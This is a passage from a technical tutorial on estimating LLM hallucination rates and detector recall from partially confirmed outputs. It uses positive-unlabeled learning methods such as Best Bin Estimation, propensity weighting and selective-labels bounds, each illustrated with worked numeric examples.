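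Without such a condition, the maximum is only an upper bound. Jain and colleagues also work out how far it exceeds the actual share of false outputs. If 20% of outputs are false, and 5% of the true outputs are indistinguishable, as a group, from a random sample of hallucinations, the maximum is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24.

A region like this seems plausible for some kinds of hallucination. A model that invents a citation may produce activations that no correct answer shares. A model that has learned a common misconception probably produces much the same activations as when it is right, but those hallucinations can lie outside the region without harming the estimate.

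### Best Bin Estimation

Garg and colleagues used this idea to build an estimator called Best Bin Estimation (BBE), in which a "bin" is the group of outputs that score above some threshold.

1. Train a classifier to separate confirmed hallucinations from the stream, holding back some outputs of both kinds. The shortcut probe will do, since only its ranking matters.
2. Score the held-back outputs.
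3. For each threshold, compute q_P, the share of confirmed hallucinations above it, and q_U, the share of the stream above it. (The published pseudocode prints these two the wrong way round.)
4. Divide q_U by q_P, and add a penalty that grows as q_P shrinks.
5. Find the threshold with the lowest total. The ratio there, without the penalty, is the estimate of π.

The reason for dividing is that q_U has two parts, one from each class. If q_N is the share of true outputs above the threshold, then q_U = πq_P + (1 − π)q_N, and so

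q_U / q_P = π + (1 − π) · q_N / q_P

Apart from sampling error, the ratio is never too low, and it is exactly right if no true output scores above the threshold. For the detector in the table, the ratio is 0.24/0.80 = 0.30. At a stricter threshold, the same detector flags 40% of the confirmed hallucinations and 8.4% of the stream, which gives 0.084/0.40 = 0.21. Only 40 of its 840 flags at that threshold are on true outputs.

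Very strict thresholds leave too few outputs to count. If 1% of hallucinations score above a threshold, one would expect 5 of the 500 confirmed ones there and a ratio of 0.20. But if chance puts 8 there and 20 from the stream, the ratio is 0.002/0.016, or 0.125. A search for the lowest ratio would pick out exactly such accidents, so BBE adds this penalty:

penalty = (1 + γ)/q_P · [√(ln(4/δ) / 2n_U) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2n_P)]

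Here n_U and n_P are the numbers of held-back outputs, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and γ is now a small positive constant, which the following figures omit.

When the confirmed set is small, the penalty can change which threshold BBE picks, and so the estimate it reports. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the developer could somehow hold back all 500 confirmed hallucinations and all 10,000 stream outputs. The penalty is 0.093 at the looser threshold and 0.186 at the stricter one. Adding these to the estimates of 0.30 and 0.21 gives totals of 0.393 and 0.396, so of these two thresholds BBE would pick the looser one and report 0.30. With 2,000 confirmed hallucinations, it would pick the stricter one and report 0.21.

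This penalty is very cautious because it has to hold at every threshold at once and for any data. The ordinary standard error of the ratio at the stricter threshold is only about 0.013. Setting δ to 0.5 would be enough to reverse the choice.

A developer who can check a few outputs should take some of them from the top bin. If a person checks 50 random outputs above the stricter threshold, about 48 should be false. Multiplying the ratio by the true share of false outputs in the bin gives 0.21 × 0.95 = 0.20. This does not require a pure region, but it still relies on SCAR. If checkers mostly confirm blatant hallucinations, q_P is too high in the top bin and the estimate of π is too low.

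BBE reduces each activation vector to a single score, which could lose information about π. Lin and Long (2018) prove in *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that the maximum stays the same if the score comes from an ideal classifier. They also connect the ratio to the older statistical problem of estimating how many null hypotheses are true among thousands of tests. John Storey's 2002 estimator for that problem uses essentially the same tail shares.

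Garg and colleagues tested BBE on datasets in which half of the unlabeled examples were positive. On film reviews, with the language model BERT as the classifier, BBE's estimate of that share was off by 0.011 on average, against 0.12 for Elkan and Noto's method. On photographs of dogs and cats, with a standard image network, it was off by 0.176. Both results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used true labels to decide when to stop training. With more training, the classifier memorizes the unlabeled examples and the estimate gets worse.

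To prevent this, Garg and colleagues alternate between estimating and training. In each round they estimate π, discard that share of the unlabeled examples, choosing those that look most positive, and train on the rest as negatives. The errors fell to 0.008 on the reviews and 0.078 on the dogs and cats, without using true labels to decide when to stop. The resulting review classifier was 87.6% accurate without being given π, compared with 86.2% for the non-negative risk with the true π. On another image task with a simpler network, though, alternating increased the error from 0.177 to 0.225.

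### Fitting the whole distribution

An alternative to searching for one good bin is to compare the two samples everywhere. Suppose that the detector gives only three scores, with the two thresholds above as the boundaries:

| Score | Share of confirmed | Share of stream | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.40 | 0.084 | 0.21 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.156 | 0.39 |
| Low | 0.20 | 0.760 | 3.80 |

One way to estimate π is to multiply the confirmed column by a number θ and choose the θ that brings it closest to the stream column. *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2016) shows that this overestimates π whenever the classes overlap, at least for common measures of distance such as the Pearson divergence. At the true θ of 0.20, the scaled column is too small in every row because it leaves out the true outputs. Raising θ improves the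 fit by making up part of the difference.

For this table, the Pearson divergence is smallest at a θ of 0.335. Elkan and Noto's method amounts to the same calculation. It would put the label frequency c at 0.149 instead of 0.25, which makes θ 0.05/0.149, or 0.335. But a θ of 0.335 implies that high-scoring hallucinations make up 13.4% of the stream, when only 8.4% of the stream scores high.

The remedy is to set the distance to infinity whenever the scaled confirmed sample exceeds the stream anywhere. In the table, θ can then rise only to 0.21, where the first row reaches its limit. This is the same upper bound as before, so this method too is exact only if some region contains only hallucinations.

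For continuous features, du Plessis and colleagues place a smooth bump on every example in both samples. For each bump they compute β, which is θ times its average height over the confirmed examples, minus its average height over the unlabeled ones. A positive β means that the scaled confirmed sample is too large near that point. They then choose the θ that minimizes

(1/λ) · Σ max(0, β)² − θ + 1

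where λ controls how much an excess costs. The formula needs no iterative training, so it is fast to compute. Bumps in a space of 4,096 dimensions are hard to place usefully, however, so a developer would probably do better to apply the method to a probe's scores.

### When some confirmed hallucinations are true

These estimators all assume that every output in the confirmed set is false. If the set includes user complaints that nobody rechecked, some of them will be about true outputs. If a quarter of the confirmed set is true, then in a region of pure hallucinations the set is only three quarters as dense as it should be, and the lowest ratio is 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27, instead of 0.20.

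Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, correct for this by estimating two maxima instead of one. The first, a, is the largest share of the stream that could be a copy of the confirmed set, here 0.267. The second, b, is the largest share of the confirmed set that could be a copy of the stream. In a region of purely true outputs, the confirmed set has 0.25 for every 0.80 in the stream, so b is 0.3125. Then

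π = a(1 − b) / (1 − ab) = 0.183 / 0.917 = 0.20

A similar formula, (1 − b)/(1 − ab), gives 0.75 as the share of the confirmed set that is actually false. It also requires that some region contain only true outputs.

They tested the method on twelve tabular datasets, with up to 25% of the labels wrong. On Spambase, a collection of emails, making 25% of the labels wrong raised the error of Elkan and Noto's method from 0.18 to 0.52, while the corrected method's error stayed near 0.04. At that noise level, the corrected method's estimate was within 0.07 of the true share on eight datasets and off by 0.13 to 0.35 on the other four. Three of those four were small, and on all four the classifier did poorly at separating labeled examples from unlabeled ones.

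The method also assumes that the wrongly labeled examples are a random sample of the negatives. Checkers are more likely to mislabel true outputs that look like hallucinations, so the correction will probably be less accurate on real complaints than on these datasets, where the researchers inserted errors at random.

### Checking a random sample

A simpler way to estimate π is to check a random sample of outputs and calculate the fraction that are false. With n checks, the standard error is √(π(1 − π)/n). If π is 0.20, 400 checks give a standard error of 0.02 and a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.24. With 2,500 checks, the interval narrows to about 0.184 to 0.216.

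This estimate requires only that the outputs are chosen at random and checked correctly, so it doesn't depend on SCAR or a pure region. It also takes 400 checks, far fewer than the 2,500 it would take to find 500 hallucinations by random checking. A developer who has the staff to confirm hallucinations can usually check a random sample too, and should prefer it to BBE.

Random checks work less well when hallucinations are rare. If π is 0.01, 400 checks will find about four hallucinations, and the interval runs from roughly 0.004 to 0.025.

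### Correcting a judge's flag rate

An LLM judge can label the entire stream, which removes most of the sampling error but adds the judge's own mistakes. The judge in the running example flags 22% of outputs. Its flags are of two kinds, as with any detector:

flag rate = recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

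π = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate) = (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.20

The ratio in BBE is this formula with the false-positive rate set to zero. For the detector at the start, that ratio is 0.24/0.80 = 0.30, but using its measured false-positive rate of 0.10 gives (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20. Even a modest number of verified true outputs is therefore valuable, because it lets you measure the false-positive rate instead of assuming it is zero in the top bin.

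If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, 10,000 judge labels would put π between 0.186 and 0.214. In practice the error rates come from a limited number of human checks. Suppose the developer has 400, on 80 false outputs and 320 true ones. The standard errors are then 0.051 for recall and 0.017 for the false-positive rate. Combining the uncertainties gives

variance of π = [var(flag rate) + π² · var(recall) + (1 − π)² · var(false-positive rate)] / (recall − false-positive rate)²

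The standard error of π is 0.029, and the interval widens to 0.14–0.26. The developer knows the false-positive rate more precisely than recall, but uncertainty in it still accounts for about 60% of the variance because the rate applies to four times as many outputs.

That interval is wider than the one from counting the false outputs in a random sample of 400. If the 400 checks are a random draw from the same stream, it is better to use them to estimate how often outputs are false among those the judge flagged and those it passed. About 64% of the checked outputs that it flagged will be false, and about 7.7% of those that it passed. Weighting these rates by the shares of all outputs that the judge flagged and passed gives 0.22 × 0.64 + 0.78 × 0.077 = 0.20, with an interval from about 0.17 to 0.23. The Rogan–Gladen formula is more useful when the judge's error rates come from elsewhere, such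 as an earlier audit or a set with equal numbers of true and false outputs.

When a model produces few false outputs, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's assumed false-positive rate. With a π of 0.05, the same judge flags 13% of outputs. A developer who believed that the false-positive rate was 0.13, when it was actually 0.10, would conclude that the model never hallucinates.

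### When π changes

An estimate of π applies only to one model answering one mix of prompts. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 outputs answer general questions and 10% of them are false, while the other 2,000 answer legal questions and 60% of them are false. Then 2,000 outputs are false, and π is 0.20. If legal questions double to 4,000 out of 10,000, 3,000 outputs will be false and π will rise to 0.30, although the model hasn't changed.

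The quantities a developer has to re-estimate depend on what has changed. The easiest case is what Garg and colleagues call label shift, where the share of hallucinations, π, changes but hallucinations and true outputs each look the same as before. The judge's recall and false-positive rate then stay the same, so the developer only has to measure the new flag rate to update π. If the flag rate rises from 0.22 to 0.28, π has risen to 0.30.

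The detector's scores also need adjusting when π changes. The new odds that an output is false are the old odds divided by the old value of π/(1 − π) and multiplied by the new one. If π falls from 0.20 to 0.05, an output that had a 50% chance of being false now has a 17% chance.

The legal example isn't pure label shift, because legal errors rise from 60% to 80% of all hallucinations. If the detector catches legal errors at a different rate from other errors, its overall recall changes too. The developer could estimate π, recall and the false-positive rate separately for each topic, or repeat the random checks on the new traffic.

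A new model requires the most work. Its activations have no fixed relation to the old model's, so it needs a new probe, a new confirmed set and a new estimate of π. A judge that reads only text can still score the new model's outputs, but its old error rates may not apply, since a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

### A PU estimate for generated text

In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) used BBE to train models that write radiology reports. Radiologists often leave minor findings out of their reports, and a model trained on those reports learns to do the same. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of X-rays found that the original reports had not mentioned 14 of 32 enlarged hearts. The paper therefore treats the findings a report mentions as labeled positives and all others as unlabeled.

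The estimation step is close to what a hallucination probe would need. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small classifier for each type of finding, using image embeddings from a frozen medical model, to separate X-rays whose reports mention the finding from the rest. They then applied BBE to the classifiers' scores on held-out images, apparently without the penalty.

The result is the share of positives among the unlabeled cases, which is lower than the overall share. In the running example, it converts to an overall share of (500 + 0.158 × 9,500)/10,000 = 0.20. Kobayashi and colleagues make the same conversion for each training batch. Because half of every batch consists of labeled positives, the prior in their loss is above 0.5, even for findings that only a few percent of reports mention.

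For mildly enlarged hearts, BBE estimated the hidden share at 0.089 in one hospital's data and 0.155 in another's. Differences in patients and reporting habits could contribute to this gap, as could estimation error, but the gap is still a good reason not to apply an estimate from one setting to another.

They also tested the effect of a wrong prior. In a balanced dataset of X-rays with and without fluid around the lungs, they removed the finding from 20% of the positive reports and trained the model with three different priors:

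| Training | Fluid cases reported | Clear cases left clear |
|---|---|---|
| No PU correction | 69% | 96% |
| Prior 0.4 (too low) | 69% | 96% |
| Prior 0.5 (correct) | 76% | 95% |
| Prior 0.6 (too high) | 81% | 93% |

The paper's main text describes a low estimate of the prior as safe, but its appendix recommends erring slightly high. The results in the table are consistent with both. Setting the prior too low loses the benefit of the correction, while setting it too high finds more cases but also produces more false alarms. Which error is preferable depends on how harmful a missed case is, both in detecting hallucinations and in reading X-rays.

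On real omissions, the correction helped with some findings but not others. For enlarged hearts, the model recovered no more omitted cases with the correction than without it. A statistical test on 46 mentioned and 102 omitted cases found that the two groups' embeddings differed, so the enlarged hearts that radiologists mentioned were not a random sample of all enlarged hearts. This may explain why the correction did not help.

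## When checking favours some outputs over others

Nearly every formula so far relies on SCAR, the assumption that all hallucinations are equally likely to end up in the confirmed set. The radiologists who left enlarged hearts out of their reports probably did not omit them at random, and there is little reason to think that people who check model outputs miss hallucinations at random. An invented court case is easy to expose because a search finds nothing, but a wrong date in an otherwise correct biography can go unnoticed for years. If the confirmed set over-represents the easy cases, a detector looks better than it is and the estimate of π is also wrong.

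### How outputs come to be checked

In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) classify labeling processes by what the propensity e(x) depends on. Under SCAR, it is constant. Under the weaker "selected at random" (SAR) assumption, it can vary only with features the developer has recorded, such as the topic or length of an answer. They call everything else "selected not at random". For hallucinations, the main worry in this group is that labeling depends on something nobody recorded, such as what the user knew about the subject.

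| Why somebody checks an output | What confirmation depends on | Assumption that fits |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor drew it at random | Nothing, if checkers make no mistakes | SCAR |
| It concerns a high-stakes topic | Topic | SAR, if the log includes the topic |
| It shares few words with a reference answer | Overlap score | SAR, but outputs above the cut-off have no chance |
| An earlier detector flagged it | The old detector's score | SAR, but outputs below the threshold have no chance |
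| It is easy to check | Length, number of claims, whether a source is online | SAR at best, since logs rarely cover all of this |
| A user complained | The user's knowledge, patience and stakes | Unrecorded causes |

To confirm an error, somebody also has to check the output and then notice the error. Kato, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data*, study a similar process in which a user has to see an item and then respond to it, and only positive responses reach the data. The propensity is the product of the two probabilities. Suppose that fact-checkers read a random half of all outputs and recognize 90% of the blatant hallucinations they read but only 10% of the subtle ones. The propensities are then 0.45 for blatant hallucinations and 0.05 for subtle ones, even though the outputs were chosen at random.

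### Blatant and subtle hallucinations

Suppose that these propensities apply to the running example, and that half of its 2,000 hallucinations are blatant and half subtle. Checkers confirm 450 of the 1,000 blatant ones and 50 of the 1,000 subtle ones, so c is still 500/2,000, or 0.25. But blatant cases make up 90% of the confirmed set and only half of all hallucinations. Bekker and Davis give the general rule that each kind of hallucination appears in the confirmed set at e(x)/c times its true frequency. Here that factor is 1.8 for blatant cases and 0.2 for subtle ones.

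A detector that catches 95% of blatant hallucinations and 25% of subtle ones has a true recall of (950 + 250)/2,000, or 60%. On the confirmed set, it catches 95% of the 450 blatant hallucinations and 25% of the 50 subtle ones, which is 440 out of 500, or 88%.

Selective checking also distorts the estimate of π. Suppose that blatant hallucinations, subtle hallucinations and true outputs occupy three separate regions of activation space. Best Bin Estimation and related methods find the region with the lowest ratio of its share of the stream to its share of the confirmed set. If blatant hallucinations are 10% of the stream and 90% of the confirmed set, their ratio is 0.11. For subtle ones, the ratio is 0.10/0.10, or 1. The methods therefore return 0.11, when the true value is 0.20. In a region that contains only hallucinations, the ratio is πc/e(x), so the estimate is πc divided by the highest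 propensity, here 0.05/0.45.

These two errors can partly cancel, so correcting only one can make a reported figure less accurate. If the detector also flags 10% of the true outputs, it raises 2,000 flags, of which 1,200 are right, for a precision of 60%. A developer who used the inflated recall with the correct π would calculate a precision of 0.88 × 2,000/2,000, or 88%. With both errors, the result would be 49%, which is closer to the actual 60%.

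A probe trained on this confirmed set also learns which kinds of output checkers tend to confirm. The shortcut, which treats unconfirmed outputs as true, now learns e(x) · P(y = 1 | x), which no longer ranks outputs by how likely they are to be false. An output that resembles the blatant cases and has a 20% chance of being false scores 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09, higher than a subtle hallucination that is certainly false, which scores 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.

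The unbiased PU risk does not fix this, even with the correct π. A flexible model trained on this risk with cross-entropy loss gives the subtle region a score of π times the region's share of the confirmed set, divided by its share of the stream, which is 0.20 × 0.10/0.10 = 0.20. Every output in the region is false, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would pass all of them.

### Weighting by the chance of confirmation

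If the developer knows e(x), the correction is simple. Each confirmed hallucination stands for 1/e(x) hallucinations in the stream, namely itself and the similar ones that nobody confirmed. A confirmed blatant case gets a weight of 1/0.45, or about 2.2, and a subtle one gets 1/0.05, or 20. The weighted recall is

(427.5/0.45 + 12.5/0.05) / (450/0.45 + 50/0.05) = (950 + 250) / 2,000 = 0.60

The weights add up to 2,000, the number of hallucinations in the stream. A developer who knows the propensities therefore gets π for free.

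Training needs one more idea. Survey statisticians would weight labeled examples of both classes, but no true output has a label here. Bekker and colleagues instead enter each confirmed output twice, once labeled "false" with weight 1/e(x) and once labeled "true" with weight 1 − 1/e(x), which is negative. Each unconfirmed output appears once, labeled "true", with a weight of 1. Written out for n outputs, with g for the probe's raw score, the propensity-weighted risk is

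risk = (1/n) · Σ { s·[(1/e)·loss(g, +1) + (1 − 1/e)·loss(g, −1)] + (1 − s)·loss(g, −1) }

To see that this works, take one hallucination and average its contribution over whether checkers confirm it. They do so with probability e, which gives

e·[(1/e)·loss(g, +1) + (1 − 1/e)·loss(g, −1)] + (1 − e)·loss(g, −1)

= loss(g, +1) + (e − 1)·loss(g, −1) + (1 − e)·loss(g, −1)

= loss(g, +1)

That is what the hallucination would contribute with full labels. A true output always has s = 0, so it contributes loss(g, −1), as it would with full labels. When e is the constant c, the formula reduces to the unbiased PU risk. For a linear probe with cross-entropy, the only change is that a weighted average replaces the plain average of the confirmed set's activations. In the three-region example, subtle hallucinations now get scores approaching 1 instead of 0.20.

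Weighting makes the estimate noisier. A standard formula, (Σ weights)²/Σ(weights²), converts a weighted sample into an equivalent number of equally weighted examples. Here it gives 2,000²/22,222, or 180, so the 500 confirmed hallucinations are about as informative as 180 random ones, and the standard error of recall rises from about 0.022 to about 0.037. Most of what the developer knows about subtle errors comes from 50 outputs. A probe with 4,096 inputs can easily memorize 50 outputs, and the weight of 20 on each increases how much doing so lowers the risk.

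Bekker and colleagues give a bound on this sampling error, but the printed bound leaves out the weights and is too low. With a loss of 1 per mistake and 10,000 outputs, the bound on the error in the estimated risk is 0.014 at 95% confidence. In the running example, the standard deviation of that error alone is 0.014.

Wrong propensities add bias on top of the noise. If the developer uses ê instead of e, the true risk minus the average estimate is

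(1/n) · Σ y·(1 − e/ê)·[loss(g, +1) − loss(g, −1)]

Since y is 0 for true outputs, only the propensities of hallucinations matter. Suppose checkers confirm 5% of subtle hallucinations, but the developer believes they confirm 10%. The weights then imply 500 subtle cases instead of 1,000, the estimate of π is 0.15, and recall is 72%. If the developer believes they confirm 2.5%, the estimate of π is 0.30 and recall is 48%. Halving the estimated propensity changes the factor 1 − e/ê twice as much as doubling it, so very low guesses are more dangerous.

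### Estimating propensities from the same data

Sometimes the developer knows e(x) from the checking protocol. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of a hospital with a rule for whom to test. Without such a rule, the developer has to estimate e(x), but can observe only the product e(x) · P(y = 1 | x), which is the share of outputs with features x that checkers confirmed.

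In the three-region example, the developer sees 1,000 outputs in region A with 450 confirmed, 1,000 in region B with 50 confirmed, and 8,000 elsewhere with none. Several assumptions explain these counts equally well:

| Assumption | False in A | False in B | π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers have confirmed every hallucination | 450 | 50 | 0.05 |
| The propensity is constant, and some region is entirely false | 1,000 | 111 | 0.11 |
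| The propensity is proportional to the probability of being false, and some region is entirely false | 1,000 | 333 | 0.13 |
| Each region is entirely true or entirely false | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 |

More data of the same kind would not help choose between the rows. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* that an unrestricted propensity is not identifiable even under the usual assumption for estimating π, that some region contains only positives.

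The last two rows show two assumptions they propose, either of which settles the matter. If the features fully determine the truth, the propensity equals the share confirmed wherever checkers have confirmed anything. If instead e(x) = k · P(y = 1 | x), the share confirmed is k · P(y = 1 | x)². The constant k is the highest share confirmed anywhere, here 0.45, so the probability of being false in region B is √(0.05/0.45), or about 0.33.

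Bekker and colleagues take a different approach. They assume that the propensity depends on only a few known features, and fit a classifier f and a propensity model e together by expectation-maximization, a method that alternates between guessing hidden values and refitting models to the guesses:

1. Start with a rough classifier, for instance one trained with the shortcut, and a rough propensity model.
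2. For each unconfirmed output, compute the probability that it is false anyway, f(1 − e)/(1 − fe).
3. Refit f with two weighted copies of each unconfirmed output, as in Elkan and Noto's second method, using that probability as the weight of the "false" copy.
4. Refit e to predict which outputs checkers confirmed, with each output weighted by its probability of being false.
5. Repeat from step 2 until both models settle.

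For an output with an even chance of being false, step 2 gives 0.35 if e is 0.45 and 0.49 if e is 0.05. The lack of a confirmation is therefore stronger evidence where checkers find more of the errors.

If the propensity depends on only a few discrete features, the data can be split into groups within which SCAR holds. The problem is then solvable if every group has some region that contains only hallucinations. Topic might work as such a feature, since an answer that cites an invented source is false on any topic. The approach doesn't work if checkers choose answers by how suspicious they seem overall, because the propensity then depends on much the same information as the classifier does.

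In tests on eight datasets of text, images and tables, Bekker and colleagues added artificial features that set the propensity between 0.2 and 0.8. Their method ranked positives above negatives significantly better than the shortcut or two methods that assume SCAR, but they had specified which features affected the propensity. The shortcut sometimes beat the SCAR methods, which are designed to label the right share of examples positive and so produce both false positives and false negatives when they label the wrong region. Bekker and colleagues call the recovered propensities very accurate because their mean squared error was below 0.1 on all datasets but one. That standard is easy to meet, since guessing 0.5 every time would give an error of at most 0.09, although many of the errors were much closer to zero.

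Gerych and colleagues compared their methods with this one. Their test most similar to an activation probe used feature vectors that a pretrained image network had computed from photographs, with propensities that varied arbitrarily between 0.1 and 0.9. The average error in the propensity was 0.13 for the method that assumes no overlap between the classes, 0.20 for expectation-maximization and 0.30 for a constant. Choosing the wrong assumption can make a classifier much less accurate, though. A classifier trained with the no-overlap propensities was wrong 75% of the time on a set of census records altered so that the classes overlapped. The error was 25% with propensities from the proportional method, whose assumption held for those records.

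### Assuming only an order

A developer may not need e(x). Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, learn a score that ranks outputs by their probability of being false, then set a threshold. They assume that outputs more likely to be false are also more likely to be confirmed, so ranking outputs by the share confirmed gives the same order. If the developer knows π, a natural threshold is the one that flags a share π of the stream.

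This assumption is weaker than a formula for e(x), and it fits cases where the outputs that are hard for checkers are also hard for the detector. When it holds, the bias may be mild. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020) found that this kind of selection shifted their data only slightly, and that under such mild shifts a method close to the ordinary non-negative risk often outperformed their own more general methods.

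For a probe on activations, however, the order assumption may fail where the probe would be most useful, because errors that are subtle to a human reader may be obvious in the activations. In the three-region example, the probe could in principle identify every subtle hallucination with certainty, but checkers confirm only 5% of them. The order assumption would rank these hallucinations below outputs that merely resemble blatant ones. A developer who wants the detector to find errors that people miss should be reluctant to assume that people's success rate follows the detector's ideal ranking.

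### Testing whether confirmation was random

SCAR implies that confirmed hallucinations have the same distribution of features as all hallucinations, which suggests a statistical test. The obstacle is that nobody has a list of all hallucinations. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, construct a substitute. In the running example, with π known to be 0.20, the procedure is:

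1. Train the shortcut probe and rank the unconfirmed outputs by its score.
2. Add the top 1,500 to the 500 confirmed ones, and treat the resulting 2,000 as the full set of hallucinations.
3. Draw a fake confirmed set by picking each of the 2,000 with probability 0.25, and measure how much its features differ from those of the full set.
4. Repeat step 3 a few hundred times.
5. Reject SCAR if the real confirmed set differs from the full set by more than nearly all the fake ones do.

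For step 3 they recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each feature, this is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the test adds up these gaps. With it, the test rejected SCAR at most 5% of the time, as intended, on seven real datasets where SCAR held.

The test's ability to detect violations varied widely. In one set of experiments, positives that were easier to tell from negatives were more likely to be labelled, which is close to the blatant/subtle case. At the weaker of two selection strengths, the test caught the violation 95% of the time on a breast cancer dataset but only 6% of the time on a dataset of image segments, barely above its false alarm rate. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a developer's data are free of the violation.

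The test also depends on π, and it can miss a violation if π is estimated from the same biased data. Suppose the developer uses the 0.11 from the three-region example. Step 2 then adds only 611 outputs. The shortcut ranks the 550 unconfirmed blatant hallucinations first, so only 61 of the added outputs are subtle hallucinations. The supposed full set has 1,000 blatant cases and 111 subtle ones. That makes it 90% blatant, the same as the confirmed set, so the test detects no violation. With the correct π, the full set is half blatant and the violation is obvious. Setting π too high adds true outputs to the supposed full set, so the test rejects SCAR too often.

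Rejection doesn't explain what went wrong either. The test compares only recorded features, so it can't tell whether checkers responded to those features or to something unrecorded that goes along with them. (A hidden cause that leaves the features of confirmed hallucinations unchanged would escape the test, but it also wouldn't bias the recall of a detector that reads only those features.)

Teisseyre and colleagues recommend the test because methods that allow for varying propensities can be less accurate than simpler ones when SCAR is true. On CIFAR-10, one such method was 72% accurate, compared with 81% for a simple SCAR method. But the two were within 2 points of each other on the other six datasets.

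### When nobody recorded the cause

A log can show how often people check legal answers, but the weights require the rate at which people identify false legal answers as false. These rates are the same only if the choice of which legal answers to check is unrelated to their truth and checks never miss an error.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 legal answers are false, and the users are lawyers who check answers that seem suspicious. They check 30% of the false answers and 5% of the true ones, for a total of 60 + 40 = 100 checks. If the developer uses the overall checking rate of 10% from the log and weights the 60 confirmed false answers by 1/0.10, the estimate is 600 false answers, three times the real number. The right weight for false answers is 1/0.30, but the developer can't calculate it without knowing which unchecked answers are false.

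*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies this problem in bail decisions. Courts learn whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases them, and judges respond to things that no dataset contains, such as a defendant's manner in court. An algorithm's accuracy on released defendants can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on all defendants.

The contraction method relies on judges who differ in leniency and receive similar cases, and it has a close counterpart in fact-checking. Suppose that two checkers each receive 1,000 random outputs. The thorough one checks 800 of hers and finds 190 false, while her colleague checks 400 of his and finds 130 false. To compare a detector with the colleague, we can have it pick 400 of the 800 outputs that she checked and count how many are false. If 150 are false, the detector chose better than he did, and every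 label used in the comparison comes from an actual check. The comparison covers only one checking rate, and it doesn't give the detector's overall recall because the 200 outputs that she skipped have no labels.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, ask when such data determine the truth about everyone. They treat the random assignment of checkers as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects which outputs get a label but has no other connection to the truth. With two checkers, their formula divides the difference in errors found by the difference in outputs checked:

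(0.19 − 0.13) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.15

The formula gives π exactly only if the gap between the two checking rates is unrelated to whether outputs are false. That condition fails here because both checkers look at suspicious outputs first. Her additional 400 checks therefore went to less suspicious outputs, and the formula's estimate is below the true value of 0.20.

Chen, Li and Mao consider this condition too strong and also derive bounds that don't require it. The thorough checker found 190 hallucinations and skipped 200 outputs, so between 190 and 390 of her 1,000 are false. For her colleague, the range is 130 to 730. Since both received random outputs, π must lie in both ranges, so it is between 0.19 and 0.39. All of this requires a log of what each checker examined, including the outputs that turned out to be true.

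Another proposal, from *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), is to add labels to cases that experts consistently treat the same way. For hallucinations, that would mean labeling an output "true" because every checker would let it pass. This seems a bad idea if checkers share a blind spot, since the detector would learn to classify their shared errors as true.

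### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy is to set checking probabilities in advance and record them. In the earlier example, 60% of 2,000 legal answers and 10% of 8,000 general answers are false. An auditor who checks a random half of the legal answers and a random 5% of the general ones will find about 600 and 40 false answers. Dividing each count by its checking probability gives an estimate of 600/0.5 + 40/0.05 = 2,000 false answers, which matches the true total. The auditor can still concentrate on the risky topic, provided that every kind of output has some chance of being checked.

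The log should also keep the 760 checked outputs that turned out to be true. With labels for both classes, weighting each checked output by one over its probability of being checked works, and the negative weights are unnecessary.

If the confirmed set already exists and nobody recorded any probabilities, the best repair is a small random audit. An audit of 400 outputs would find about 80 hallucinations, 40 of each kind, which would imply that the stream contains between about 700 and 1,300 subtle hallucinations. Since checkers had confirmed 50 of them, the propensity for subtle cases is between about 0.04 and 0.07, which is precise enough to give useful weights. The audit also supplies the π that the SCAR test and the order-based threshold need. The auditors have to be better at recognizing subtle errors than the original checkers, or the audit will repeat the bias.

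The audit alone measures recall almost as precisely as the two sets combined. Its 80 hallucinations give a standard error of 0.055. Using the audit to estimate the mix of blatant and subtle cases, and the 500 hallucinations confirmed earlier to estimate recall on each kind, lowers this only to 0.050. The earlier set is more useful for training, where it adds 450 blatant and 50 subtle examples to the audit's 40 of each.

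Weighting can't correct for outputs that had no chance of being checked. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) get exact answers by weighting only if recorded features explain which cases were labelled and every kind of case has a real chance of a label. Otherwise they derive bounds. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are in a language that no checker reads. Among the other 9,000, 1,620 are false and the detector catches 972 of them, or 60%. It also flags 200 of the 1,000 outputs that no checker can read. If those 200 are true and the other 800 are false, its overall recall is 972/2,420, or 40%. If the 200 are false and the 800 are true, its recall is 1,172/1,820, or 64%.

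Bounds this wide can still show which of two detectors is better. Suppose a second detector makes 100 more errors than the first on the 9,000 readable outputs, and the two disagree on only 50 of the others. Even if the second detector is right about all 50, it still makes 50 more errors overall.

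## Guessing labels for the unchecked outputs

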